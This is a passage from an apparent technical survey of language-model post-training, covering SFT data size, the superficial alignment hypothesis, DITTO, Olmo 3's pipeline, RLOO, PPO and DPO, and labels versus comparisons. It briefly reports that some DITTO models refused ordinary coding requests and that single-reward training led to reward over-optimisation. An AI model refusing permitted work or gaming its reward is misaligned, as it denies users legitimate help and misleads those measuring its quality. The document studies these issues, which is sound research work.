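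Small additions to the training set could have large effects. Without any example conversations, LIMA failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten test dialogues. With 30 dialogues added, it failed on one of 46. The refusals worked less well. LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it gave one user advice on secretly sedating a neighbour's dog.

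Zhou and colleagues saw these results as strong support for what they named the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use with people. If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

Another Meta team came to a similar view while building Llama 2. Touvron and colleagues started with public instruction data, but results improved notably when they set aside millions of third-party examples and used far fewer from their own annotators, stopping at 27,540. When they examined 180 examples, they found that the SFT model's answers were often as good as the handwritten ones, and concluded that they could shift annotation effort to comparisons. Demonstrations add little once a model writes as well as its annotators, but the annotators can still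 judge which of its answers is better.

### Copying the style without the knowledge

Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. About 70 crowd workers then compared the results with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, and rated about 70% of the imitation model's outputs as equal or better. But on benchmarks of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the same training did not improve on the base model and sometimes made it worse. For example, when asked how one family of reinforcement-learning algorithms improves on another, the imitation model gave an answer with the same structure as ChatGPT's, including an opening overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, but the content was completely wrong.

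This study used machine-generated demonstrations, but SFT treats human-written ones the same way. If an answer contains a fact the model hasn't learned, training still teaches it to imitate the confident phrasing around that fact. A larger base model helped far more than additional examples, which supports the idea that knowledge comes mostly from pretraining. But the study weakens LIMA's main evidence, which also came from crowd workers, who can miss factual errors in a well-presented answer.

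Imitation did work on a narrow task. Training on 6,000 synthetic question-and-answer pairs, similar to those in a benchmark of Wikipedia facts, raised accuracy on that benchmark nearly to ChatGPT's level.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, showed that accuracy scores and a judge's preferences can favour different models. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school maths problems with worked solutions. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the maths copy solved 46.5%. But GPT-4o, judging the answers with LIMA's own evaluation prompt, preferred the LIMA copy on 84.4% of the problems and the maths copy on 0.24%. On questions that require linking several facts, however, the judge preferred the more accurate model.

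They also varied the number of examples. Formatting stopped improving after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. Accuracy grew in proportion to D^(1/b), where D is the number of examples and b is a constant fitted for each model and task. Each doubling of the data therefore multiplied accuracy by the same factor, with no sign of the plateau seen in LIMA's ablation.

### Where the hypothesis stands

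Later work has mostly found that the hypothesis holds better for some subjects than others. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defined superficial knowledge as whatever a base model could gain from changes to its output layer alone. These changes were enough for safety and avoiding toxic text, but left a gap on maths and factual questions. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites findings that alignment mostly changes the first few tokens of a response and the words that mark its style.

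Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the dispute has lasted because nobody defined the terms. They propose measuring the complexity of a task T as the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches a score δ on it:

C(T_δ | θ) = the shortest such program that may use a model with weights θ.

The program can contain a prompt, a compressed set of training examples or a small set of extra weights. The hypothesis is that, with a pretrained model available, many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one.

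On the school maths benchmark, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without a program. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the score of the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that.

This is good evidence that adapting a model takes little information, but it is weaker evidence about how much work adaptation takes. The program's length does not include the data and computing used to find it, and a developer has to pay for both. The definition also sets no threshold for "short" or for a good score, so evidence that skills keep improving with more data no longer contradicts the hypothesis, and the hypothesis no longer predicts that a thousand examples will be enough.

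Lambert rejects the hypothesis as a guide to current practice. Base models can now learn long chains of reasoning through reinforcement learning on maths problems and then score higher on a range of other reasoning tests, so the training changes more than the format of their answers. Small datasets may still be enough to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) found that a minimal set of examples showing only the form of an answer was enough for SFT, and that the reasoning improved during later reinforcement learning. However, it tested only a model with about a billion parameters.

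There is little evidence that very small datasets can teach skills. *STORM-BORN* (2025) got better maths scores from 100 carefully checked derivations than from sets of 500 or 2,000, but the 100 examples raised the model's accuracy only from 7.96% to 8.80%. *From Macro to Micro* (2025) compared sets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 examples. The larger sets usually gave better results, although some smaller sets with more varied answers outperformed larger, more uniform ones.

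In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), increasing the training set from 5,000 to 15,000 examples reduced the loss on unseen examples by about 20% for one dataset and 8% for another. A lower loss may not mean better answers. While training LIMA, Zhou and colleagues saw the loss on unseen examples rise as the answers improved, and they chose the final version by hand.

A few hundred to a few thousand good examples are probably enough to teach a model a consistent tone and format. More examples usually help with maths, coding or specialist knowledge, though how much depends on the subject.

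### Curation becomes a pipeline

Zhou and colleagues said the main limitation of their approach was the mental effort of writing good examples. Lambert now suggests around a million prompts for an excellent general model, and notes that large synthetic datasets work best on most tasks. Because no team can write or check a million answers by hand, developers combine existing datasets, have models write the answers and use other models to filter them. Each step brings back some of the complexity that a curated dataset was meant to avoid.

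The first decision is how much of each type of data to include. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) labelled the examples in two public collections, Tülu and SmolTalk, by quality and type of task, and used the labels to build a new dataset. It was 14% smaller than Tülu and 27% smaller than SmolTalk, and models trained on it did better across a set of benchmarks. The best proportions depended on the task, so choosing them also means choosing what the model will be good at.

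Using models to filter fine-tuning data is now common. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) lists several studies in which using automatic scores to discard much of the data improved results. A model that grades answers before training does much the same job as a reward model, so it may well have the same biases.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the grading. *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) took the 1,000 examples with the longest answers from standard datasets. This selection consistently beat both LIMA's manual selection and AlpaGasus, which uses GPT-3.5 to score each example. Zhao and colleagues suggest that long answers contain more to learn from and are harder to overfit. The result could also be partly due to judges preferring longer answers.

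Curators can also cut too much. *IKS-Instruct* (2026) is a dataset for teaching models about Indian knowledge systems. A panel of five model judges gave 6.39 to a model trained on a version with 13,882 examples and 6.33 to one trained on 20,000, which included some noisy machine-written maths. Heavily curating the dataset down to 7,130 examples improved several measures of its quality, but the model's score fell to 6.12. A general-purpose model not trained on the dataset scored 6.54.

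The quality of demonstrations is hard to control from outside, even when people write them. Touvron and colleagues found that demonstrations from different annotation companies could produce markedly different models. The finished dataset contains the chosen answers, but usually not the rejected ones or the reasons for rejecting them.

### A handful of examples from one person

Some tasks, such as writing emails in one person's voice, never have thousands of examples. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduces DITTO, a method that learns from fewer than ten. SFT has no negative examples, so DITTO uses the model's own outputs as negatives, on the assumption that the user's demonstration is better than anything the model would have written.

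DITTO first runs a little ordinary SFT on the demonstrations. The model then answers the same prompts, and each answer is paired with the user's demonstration and marked as the worse of the two. DPO trains the model on these comparisons, the updated model writes new answers, and the cycle repeats. Seven demonstrations with ten model answers each yield 70 comparisons per round without human judging. In each training batch, 70% of the comparisons set the demonstrations against the latest answers and 20% set them against earlier answers. The remaining 10% treat later answers as better than earlier ones.

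In the first test, Shaikh and colleagues trained a separate model for each of 20 authors, using seven of that author's texts, and had GPT-4 judge which output sounded more like the author. On emails and blog posts, DITTO won 72% of its comparisons with the other methods and plain SFT won 57%. On news articles, the figures were 83% and 74%.

They also ran a study with 16 people, each of whom supplied four emails and then made blind comparisons between outputs for new tasks:

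| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DITTO | 68.8% |
| Plain SFT | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 with the user's emails in the prompt | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt the user had refined | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with no examples | 27.3% |

DITTO and SFT used the 7-billion-parameter Mistral. Even plain SFT on four emails did slightly better than a much stronger model with the same emails in its prompt. Many participants were doctoral students experienced in writing prompts, but they still communicated their style better through examples than through prompts.

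One of the researchers also labelled 500 comparisons to see whether they could replace four demonstrations. When both responses came from the original model, training on the comparisons brought it no closer to DITTO's results. Choosing between two generic emails reveals little about a person's style if neither sounds like that person. When the responses came from a model already fine-tuned on the demonstrations, the comparisons helped, but 500 were not enough to match DITTO. This was one person's data, so the number of comparisons needed to replace a demonstration may be very different for other people and tasks.

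DITTO requires little from the user, but it is more complex than SFT. Training on seven demonstrations took 15 minutes, compared with two minutes for SFT. DITTO also depends on generating new answers during training. When the researchers generated them all at the start, the win rate in a separate test dropped from 70% to 57%. The method also needs a model that can already follow instructions.

The method's assumption suits personal style better than factual questions. If the cook demonstrates "356 °F" and the model writes "That's 356 °F", DITTO counts the model's correct answer as a loss. Such narrow training can also damage other abilities. Some DITTO models refused to write programs and gave replies such as "I have no idea how to write code." Shaikh and colleagues solved this by storing what the model had learned in a removable set of extra weights and sending other requests to the original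 model.

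## Why the pipelines grew, and which added parts pay

Training pipelines for general-purpose assistants are far larger than DITTO's, and may now include millions of example answers, hundreds of thousands of response pairs and several kinds of reward. Each part has a plausible purpose, but to find out whether it helps, researchers have to run an *ablation*, in which they remove or replace that part and keep everything else the same.

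### The stages of Olmo 3

Few developers publish enough for outsiders to study a whole pipeline. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, did so for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. Both go through three stages of fine-tuning (the figures for Think are those of the 7B model):

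| Stage | Prompts, Think | Prompts, Instruct | Where the signal comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2,268,468 | 2,152,112 | Answers mostly from other models |
| DPO | 200,000 | 259,922 | Pairs of answers from stronger and weaker models |
| Reinforcement learning | 104,869 | 171,950 | Automatic checks and an AI judge |

For one set of programming problems in the SFT data, QwQ-32B wrote up to 16 solutions per problem, and the team kept those that passed test cases from GPT-4.1. In the DPO pairs for Think, the preferred answer came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller. The team assumed the larger model's answer would be better, so these pairs needed no judge. For Instruct, the team added pairs in which GPT-4.1 had scored answers from several models.

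The last stage uses five kinds of reward:

- **Maths:** a program compares the result with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0.
- **Code:** the reward depends on whether the program passes a set of tests.
- **Precise instructions:** small functions check constraints in the prompt, and the response earns 1 only if it meets all of them.
- **Chat with a reference answer:** an AI judge compares the response with the reference and gives a score from 0 to 1.
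- **Open-ended chat:** the judge scores the response without a reference.

About four-fifths of Think's prompts had an automatic check, and Qwen3 32B judged the answers to the rest. Training for the previous generation, described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), already ended with reinforcement learning on automatically checked rewards, and Olmo 3 extended these rewards from maths to code and chat. Olmo 3 has more rewards than InstructGPT, but its developers trained none of them on human comparisons.

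### Judges, rubrics and the people behind them

An AI judge that returns one overall score has the same drawback as a labeller who does so: nobody can see what the score rewards. A *rubric* breaks the judgement into written criteria. *RubricHub* (2026) gives each criterion j a weight wⱼ and has a model decide whether the response meets it (sⱼ = 1) or not (sⱼ = 0). The reward is

r(x, y) = Σⱼ wⱼsⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ.

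A rubric for the cook's question might give 5 points for stating 356 °F, 2 for a usable dial setting and 1 for brevity. Answer A, "356 °F. On most ovens, set the dial to 350", scores 8/8. Answer B, the bare formula, scores 1/8, for brevity. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, a rubric score has a fixed zero point. *RubricHub* also uses rubric scores to pick the best of several models' answers for SFT.

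The choice of criteria matters a good deal. *Rubricon* (2026) trained two versions of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,204 health questions, differing only in which set of automatically written rubrics they used. It then graded their answers to 500 other questions against rubrics written by experts. One version scored higher than the other at every checkpoint. The same Gemini model did the scoring in training and in the test, so both versions may have learned something about which answers that model scores highly.

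People still contribute to these pipelines, but in different ways. Real users wrote the 302,406 prompts that Olmo 3 Instruct's SFT data took from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Subject experts wrote some of the reference answers. The developers chose between finished versions partly by reading answers to informal "vibe-test" questions. Their impressions could outweigh benchmark scores. For example, they preferred a version with shorter answers although it scored lower on maths. They also capped WildChat at 35% of the preference prompts, apparently because of what they saw when reading WildChat prompts.

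### The case for more parts

The best argument for the added parts starts from Lambert's point that judging is easier than writing. A cook who cannot convert Celsius to Fahrenheit can still see that Answer B doesn't do the conversion. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to what a network has to learn in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. In their maze example, a model that judges routes only has to recognise whether a route reaches the goal without going through a wall, while a model that finds routes has to know which way to turn in every cell.

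A reward model can also provide more training signal from a limited number of human judgements, because it scores every new response the policy writes during PPO. Those responses contain the policy's current mistakes, which a fixed set of demonstrations does not.

Imitation can also stop working. When Ettinger and colleagues continued SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B, the average score of a 7B Think model on ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they paired the same answers with much worse ones from Qwen3 0.6B and trained with DPO, the score rose to 72.9 instead. Training on the difference between good and bad answers could still improve the model when imitating the good ones no longer did.

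Finally, combining several rewards can keep a model from over-optimizing any one of them. Training only on precise instructions raised the Olmo model's score on IFEval, which tests such instructions, but lowered its score on AlpacaEval, in which an AI judge compares chat answers. With a mixture of rewards, the model did about as well on IFEval and kept its AlpacaEval score. In each domain, the mixture earned less reward during training than single-domain training did but did no worse on the tests, which suggests that it made reward hacking harder. The protection is incomplete, though. During the final reinforcement-learning stage, the 32B Instruct model's score on a maths benchmark rose from 86.6 to 93.4, but its AlpacaEval score dropped from 69.7 to 59.8.

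### What the parts cost

PPO's four networks take up a lot of memory, and its results depend heavily on settings unrelated to human feedback. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, trained a 34-billion-parameter code model on programming problems. After SFT, it solved 38.6% of the introductory problems within five attempts. PPO with a batch size of 64 reduced this to 18.0%. Rescaling the reward signal, enlarging the batches and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%.

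Reinforcement learning also spends most of its time generating text. For the 32B Think model, Ettinger and colleagues used 20 machines to write responses and eight to update the policy, and those eight spent 75% of their time waiting. Fine-tuning took about nine of the 56 days from the start of pretraining to the final evaluation, because the team had to repeat stages with different settings. They later continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 processors. At their assumed price of $2 per processor-hour, that single run would cost about $226,000.

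The expense of these pipelines makes it hard to know which parts improve the results. The team could not afford to test all their datasets and algorithmic choices, and they trained the 32B model with the mixture of rewards they had developed for the 7B model.

Outsiders usually know even less, because they cannot read the instructions a company gave its labellers. Open releases solve part of this problem. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, reran Olmo 3's three stages at the 7B size, and its DPO run needed only eight processors. But the answers and judgements in Olmo 3's data come from models such as Qwen3 and GPT-4.1, whose labelling instructions are not in the release. Olmo 3 may have picked up these models' preferences without anyone having written them down.

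### REINFORCE against PPO

PPO treats every token as a separate decision, so it needs a value function. But in RLHF, the reward model scores only the finished response. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) therefore returned to REINFORCE, a 1992 algorithm, and treated the whole response as one decision.

Their best version, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), draws k responses to the same prompt and compares each reward with the average of the others. The update for response i is

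[rᵢ − average of the other k − 1 rewards] × ∇ log π(yᵢ | x),

where ∇ log π is the direction in which the model's parameters must move to make the response more probable. Suppose four answers to the cook earn 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0. The other three average 0.4 for the best answer and 0.8 for the worst, so the updates have weights of +0.8 and −0.8. The middle two get +0.27 and −0.27. The other responses do the job of the value function, which is no longer necessary.

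Ahmadian and colleagues tested this on summaries and on dialogue, using models with about 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with reference answers from the datasets:

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue, Pythia model | Dialogue, Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RAFT, four responses per prompt | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% |
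| REINFORCE with a running average | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

Their explanation is that PPO was built for models that start with nearly random behaviour, where a single bad update can be disastrous. After SFT, a language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens. PPO's limit on update size took effect less than 5% of the time, and removing it did no harm.

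PPO lost by a suspiciously large margin on the Llama model. Its dialogue answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO and 104.4 for DPO. PPO depends heavily on its settings, so this may have been a poor run. The comparison also lacked human evaluation. The results are good evidence that RLOO can match PPO with a simpler setup, but weak evidence that PPO is 30 points worse.

Later practice has gone the same way. Olmo 3 uses a modified form of GRPO, an algorithm that subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, including that response in the average. With k responses, this gives exactly (k − 1)/k times the RLOO weight, so the best of the four answers above gets 0.6 instead of 0.8. Olmo 3 also has no value function. Ettinger and colleagues removed the KL penalty too and saw no over-optimisation as a result, although Ahmadian and colleagues consider the penalty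 crucial. The disagreement may come from the rewards, since a learned reward model overrates some strange answers, while a program that compares two numbers is harder to exploit. Olmo 3 does keep PPO's limit on updates, which matters more when responses may come from a slightly outdated policy.

### A reward model without reinforcement learning

RAFT, the second method in the table, is even simpler. The policy writes several responses, the reward model picks the best, and ordinary SFT trains the policy to imitate it. SuperHF, from 2023, works much the same way but adds a KL penalty to the SFT loss.

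Averaged over the three tests, RAFT won 59.5% of its comparisons with four responses per prompt, against 61.9% for RLOO. With two responses per prompt, RAFT won 56.1% and RLOO 61.3%. Dropping reinforcement learning therefore lowered the win rate by about two points with four responses and about five with two. RAFT learns nothing from the responses it rejects, and its results worsened more than RLOO's when Ahmadian and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, since one wrong score is enough to make it train on a bad response. RAFT still beat DPO on all three tests with four responses, but only on summaries with two.

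RRHF, another method from 2023, ranks several responses and trains the policy to give the higher-ranked ones more probability. It did poorly in Xu and colleagues' dialogue tests, where GPT-4 preferred RRHF's answers in 29% of cases and the SFT model's in 34%. Against the same SFT model, PPO won 58% of comparisons and lost 13%. Xu and colleagues class RRHF with the methods that have no explicit reward model, so we can infer little about RAFT or SuperHF from its poor results.

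### PPO against DPO

DPO drops both the reward model and the fresh responses. Xu and colleagues show what can go wrong in an example with three possible responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never produces the third. The data contain one comparison, in which the first response beat the second. DPO's loss reaches its minimum when the second response has a probability of zero, regardless of how the rest is divided between the other two. A policy can therefore minimize the loss while giving the third response a probability of 0.9, whereas PPO's KL penalty rules out such a policy.

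Something similar happened in a safety test with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. DPO produced safe responses 55.4% of the time when it started from a model trained on unrelated instructions, and 71.8% after extra SFT on safe responses from the same dataset. PPO reached 99.5% without the extra SFT. Iterative DPO, in which the current policy generates new responses and a reward model labels them, reached 99.9% after four rounds, though its answers were less helpful than PPO's.

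In general dialogue the difference was smaller. GPT-4 preferred PPO to DPO in 42% of cases and DPO to PPO in 30%. PPO also led iterative DPO, by 36% to 28%. The difference was largest in competition programming, where the SFT model solved 15.2% of the test problems, the PPO model solved 22.4% and the DPO model solved none. But PPO's reward there came from running test cases, so this result is evidence about the training method, not about learned reward models.

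Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a broader comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They started from one 13-billion-parameter model, used five preference datasets, and gave DPO and PPO's reward model the same data. PPO averaged 0.7 points higher than DPO across 11 benchmarks. It scored higher on coding (by 2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), and lower on truthfulness (by 2.5).

The choice of data made much more difference than switching from DPO to PPO. Across 14 datasets, models trained with DPO had average scores between 51.5 and 61.0. The starting model had scored 56.8, so training on some human preferences made it worse. The lowest score came from training on votes from a public chatbot arena, which reduced the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. The best dataset contained AI ratings of separate qualities such as helpfulness. Averaging these ratings instead of using one overall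 rating raised the score from 60.3 to 61.0, as large as the average gain from switching to PPO.

Increasing the reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised accuracy on school maths from 53% to 58%, but the overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8.

The models used in these 2024 experiments are now outdated. The experiments also leave unexplained why PPO, the longer pipeline, often produces a better policy than DPO when DPO and PPO's reward model are trained on the same comparisons.

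### Why the detour through a reward model can help

A reward model contains no information about human preferences beyond what was already in the comparisons. New responses from the policy add none either, because the reward model labels them. Swamy and colleagues proved that RLHF and direct training on the comparisons have the same solution under ideal conditions, where optimisation is exact and the reward models and policies can express the same set of scores.

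They then looked for the difference in practice, using summaries of online posts. They trained both the offline and online versions with DPO to avoid comparing two optimisers. The offline version trained on the original human comparisons. For the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries per prompt, and a reward model trained on the same comparisons selected the best and worst. Both versions started from the same SFT model and took the same number of training steps. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher at every dataset size they tried.

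The number of examples alone did not explain the advantage of online training, because nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped. The advantage also did not depend on the varied origins of the human data, since a round of online training still improved the DPO policy when all the responses came from one model.

Swamy and colleagues conclude that judging a summary is a simpler task than writing one, so a network can learn it from fewer comparisons. In their experiments, a separate reward model predicted unseen comparisons more accurately than the scores implied by a DPO policy, although both used the same kind of network and the same data. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries almost as well as one of equal size. On their account, reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that score well under the simpler reward model.

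If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Two experiments tested this. In the first, the summaries were only two words long, which left little to plan, and another round of online training improved the DPO policy by about one point at most. In the second, the score was the overlap between a summary and a particular human-written one. A judge would have to know the human summary to score accurately, and could then write it down. Online training brought no improvement in this experiment.

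One task and an AI judge are limited evidence for a general theory, and Swamy and colleagues do not rule out other contributing factors. But the result suggests that, as a rule of thumb, a separate reward model should add little when judging an answer takes the same knowledge as producing it. For example, a model that can judge whether "356 °F" is right must know the conversion, so it could have answered the question itself. A reward model should add more for an essay or a long conversation, where a reader can recognise quality that is hard to plan word by word.

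### Which parts can go

The value function is the hardest part of the pipeline to justify. RLOO did better without it, and Olmo 3 reached strong results without it on much longer answers. The KL penalty can be dropped in some settings, but a team that relies on a learned reward model has more reason to keep it. Reinforcement learning itself did only modestly better than copying the best of four fresh responses.

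Fresh responses and a way to score them are harder to leave out. Iterative DPO beat ordinary DPO in dialogue, and Swamy and colleagues found a large gain from changing only the source of the training pairs. For maths and code, the scorer can be a program instead of a reward model trained on human comparisons.

Whole stages can also earn their place. Ettinger and colleagues tested the four combinations on the 7B Think model:

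| Training | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT and reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| All three | 74.1 |

DPO added 2.6 points and reinforcement learning 1.8, and together they added 4.0, so their gains overlapped little. These figures are averages, each from a single run, and the effects varied widely by task. On precise instructions, reinforcement learning produced all of the improvement and DPO slightly lowered the score.

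Better components did not always improve a stage. For Instruct, the team replaced its older preference data with pairs that stronger models had written and judged, but the average on nine benchmarks barely changed, going from 55.5 to 55.4. The answers were now all good, so those in each pair differed little in quality. Including answers from weak models and using the worst answer as the rejected one raised the average to 57.4. Adding the pairs from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B raised it to 60.4.

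These changes simplify training but do little to simplify the feedback people give. When RLOO replaces PPO, labellers still have to read two responses and choose one. REINFORCE needs only one number per response, which a thumbs-up could supply. But a user rates only the answer on the screen, while RLOO may need scores for four new answers to the same prompt, and for more after every update. Unless an automatic check can score these answers, developers have to train a model on users' clicks to score the ones no user sees.

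## What one label tells, and what a comparison tells

A model that learns to score answers from users' clicks is limited by the information in those clicks. Each click records one person's verdict on one answer, but factors other than the answer also affect that verdict.

### The prompt problem

Suppose a cook asks whether a burnt cake can be saved. It can't, and even a kind and accurate answer will disappoint. Another cook wants a name for a sourdough starter and is happy with almost anything. A logistic model can describe the difference:

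P(good) = σ(a(x) + q(x, y)).

Here a(x) is how favourably people respond to prompt x whatever the answer, and q(x, y) is how much answer y improves or worsens their verdict. Let a be −1 for the burnt cake and +1 for the sourdough, and let q be +0.5 for a better answer and −0.5 for a worse one. People then approve at these rates:

| Prompt | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Burnt cake (−1) | 38% | 18% |
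| Sourdough name (+1) | 82% | 62% |

On each prompt, the better answer gets more approval. But each user normally sees a single answer, so the records may contain only the better answer about the cake, with 38% approval, and the worse answer about the sourdough, with 62%.

A comparison avoids this problem because both answers respond to the same prompt, so a(x) cancels out of the difference between their scores. That difference is 1 for both the cake and the sourdough, so under the Bradley–Terry formula the better answer wins 73% of the time on each prompt. Anything else that affects both scores equally, such as a judge's strictness or bad mood, also cancels.

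In principle, a reward model trained on binary labels can account for the prompt effect, because its input includes the prompt as well as the answer. It could learn to give low scores to every answer about a burnt cake. Lowering the scores of all answers to a prompt by the same amount does not affect reinforcement learning.

Most prompts occur only once, so the model has to estimate a(x) from similar prompts. Errors in this estimate matter when certain kinds of prompts tend to get certain kinds of answers. If answers to medical questions usually include a warning, and worried people rarely press thumbs-up, the model may learn that warnings are bad. Comparing two answers to the same question, one with a warning and one without, would directly test whether the warning makes the answer worse.

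Long conversations make the problem worse. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* points out that a label at the end of a conversation may be a reaction to the last response, to an earlier one or to something in the user's own messages.

### How many labels equal one comparison

Even when every judgement concerns the same prompt, a binary label carries less information about which answer is better than a comparison does. For example, two answers might be nearly equal in quality, with people approving each about half the time. In a logistic model, a yes-or-no judgement with probability p carries p(1 − p) units of information about the underlying score, which is 1/4 when p is 0.5. The variance of an estimate is one divided by the total information from the judgements used to make it.

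- **Binary labels:** a team collects n labels, half of them on each answer. Each answer's score has a variance of 1 / (n/2 × 1/4), or 8/n. Subtracting one score from the other adds the variances, so the difference has a variance of 16/n.
- **Comparisons:** a team collects m comparisons, which measure the difference directly. Its variance is 1 / (m × 1/4), or 4/m.

These are equal when n = 4m, so one comparison gives as much information about the difference as four binary labels. Measuring the difference with a standard error of 0.1 takes 400 comparisons or 1,600 labels. Labels need a factor of two more data because they are split between two answers, and another factor of two because the errors in both scores add up.

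This calculation assumes that a comparison is exactly as noisy as a single label, but that depends on where the noise comes from. If a judge misjudges each answer independently, a comparison contains both errors, so its noise variance doubles and its information falls to 1/8. The team then needs 800 comparisons to match the 1,600 labels, so each comparison is worth two labels. A comparison also requires reading two answers, as two labels do, so comparisons no longer have any advantage per answer read.

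The four-to-one ratio is correct if half the noise variance in a label comes from things that would affect both answers equally, such as the judge's strictness. If more than half does, comparisons do even better.

The ratio also changes with the approval rate, p. If a comparison is as noisy as a label, it is worth 1 / [p(1 − p)] labels, which is about 11 when people approve 90% of answers and about 100 when they approve 99%. As a chatbot improves, each thumbs-up therefore helps less to distinguish one good answer from another. Comparisons lose most of their advantage when the two answers differ a lot. With scores of +1.5 and −1.5, one comparison is worth only about 1.2 labels.

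Experiments are needed to find out how noisy each kind of judgement is. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) considers the same question for numerical scores. It gives scores and comparisons separate noise levels and examines how much less noisy comparisons must be to be the better choice for the same number of judgements. An earlier paper, *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), reports experiments on various tasks in which individual scores were often much noisier than individual comparisons. This favours the higher ratios, although the experiments used numerical scores, not good/bad labels.

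The same paper repeats the common view that people find comparisons easier or quicker to make than labels. With long chatbot answers, though, most of the time probably goes into reading. Suppose, for illustration, that reading an answer takes 30 seconds and deciding takes five. A label then takes 35 seconds, and a comparison takes 65 because it involves reading two answers. If a comparison provides four times as much information as a label, it provides about twice as much per minute of work, but if it provides only twice as much, there is hardly any difference per minute.

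Chatbot users have already read the answer, so labeling it takes one tap, while comparing means reading a second answer they didn't ask for. A product that can collect ten times as many labels as comparisons may therefore learn more from labels, even if it takes four labels to match one comparison, as long as it can deal with the prompt problem.

### Better, or good enough

Unlike a comparison, a binary label records whether an answer is acceptable. Adding a tie option to comparisons doesn't provide this information, because a tie can mean either that both answers are good or that both are bad, as Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) note in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*.

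In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) gave annotators a separate option for pairs in which neither response was valid. The difference carries over to their reward models. One model learned to predict ratings from 0 to 4, and its scores usually stay within that range and keep their meaning, so a team can discard every answer below 3. Their best model trained on comparisons produces scores with no fixed zero point, which ran from −33.5 to 2.65 on a standard benchmark. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend the model trained on ratings for filtering example answers.

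The output of a model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks also has a clear meaning, because it is the predicted chance of approval. But that chance includes the prompt effect, so a filter that requires a 50% chance would throw out the best possible answer about the burnt cake and keep the worse answer about the sourdough.

### How reliably people rate and compare

Most of the evidence on annotators concerns ratings on a scale, which are more informative than good/bad labels. If the noise is bell-shaped and the scale is fine enough, one rating gives about as much information as 1.6 good/bad labels. Results for ratings therefore probably overstate how informative a thumbs-up button would be.

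Kreutzer and colleagues wanted to know why an earlier translation system had failed to learn from 148,000 star ratings by users of an online shop. They suspected that the ratings were unreliable, so they ran a controlled test with 400 pairs of English translations of German sentences from TED talks. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations one at a time on a five-point scale, and fourteen others chose the better translation in each pair or said they had no preference. The students saw some items twice, which let the researchers measure how consistent each student was.

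They measured reliability with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

| | Five-point ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Agreement of people with themselves | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Ease, from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy) | 4.8 | 5.7 |

People were more consistent with themselves when comparing translations than when rating them, but with so few participants the difference was not statistically significant. The lack of a clear advantage is notable because the researchers had picked pairs that differed in quality, which should make comparing easier. Students who rated translations found it hard to weigh different kinds of error, and those who compared them had trouble when the two were similar or similarly bad.

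Part of the disagreement in the ratings arose because some people use the top of a scale more than others. When Kreutzer and colleagues adjusted each person's ratings to the same average and spread, agreement between people rose from 0.23 to 0.28. Keeping only the eight most self-consistent raters raised it to 0.51. The same kind of selection left five of the people who made comparisons, and their agreement was 0.39.

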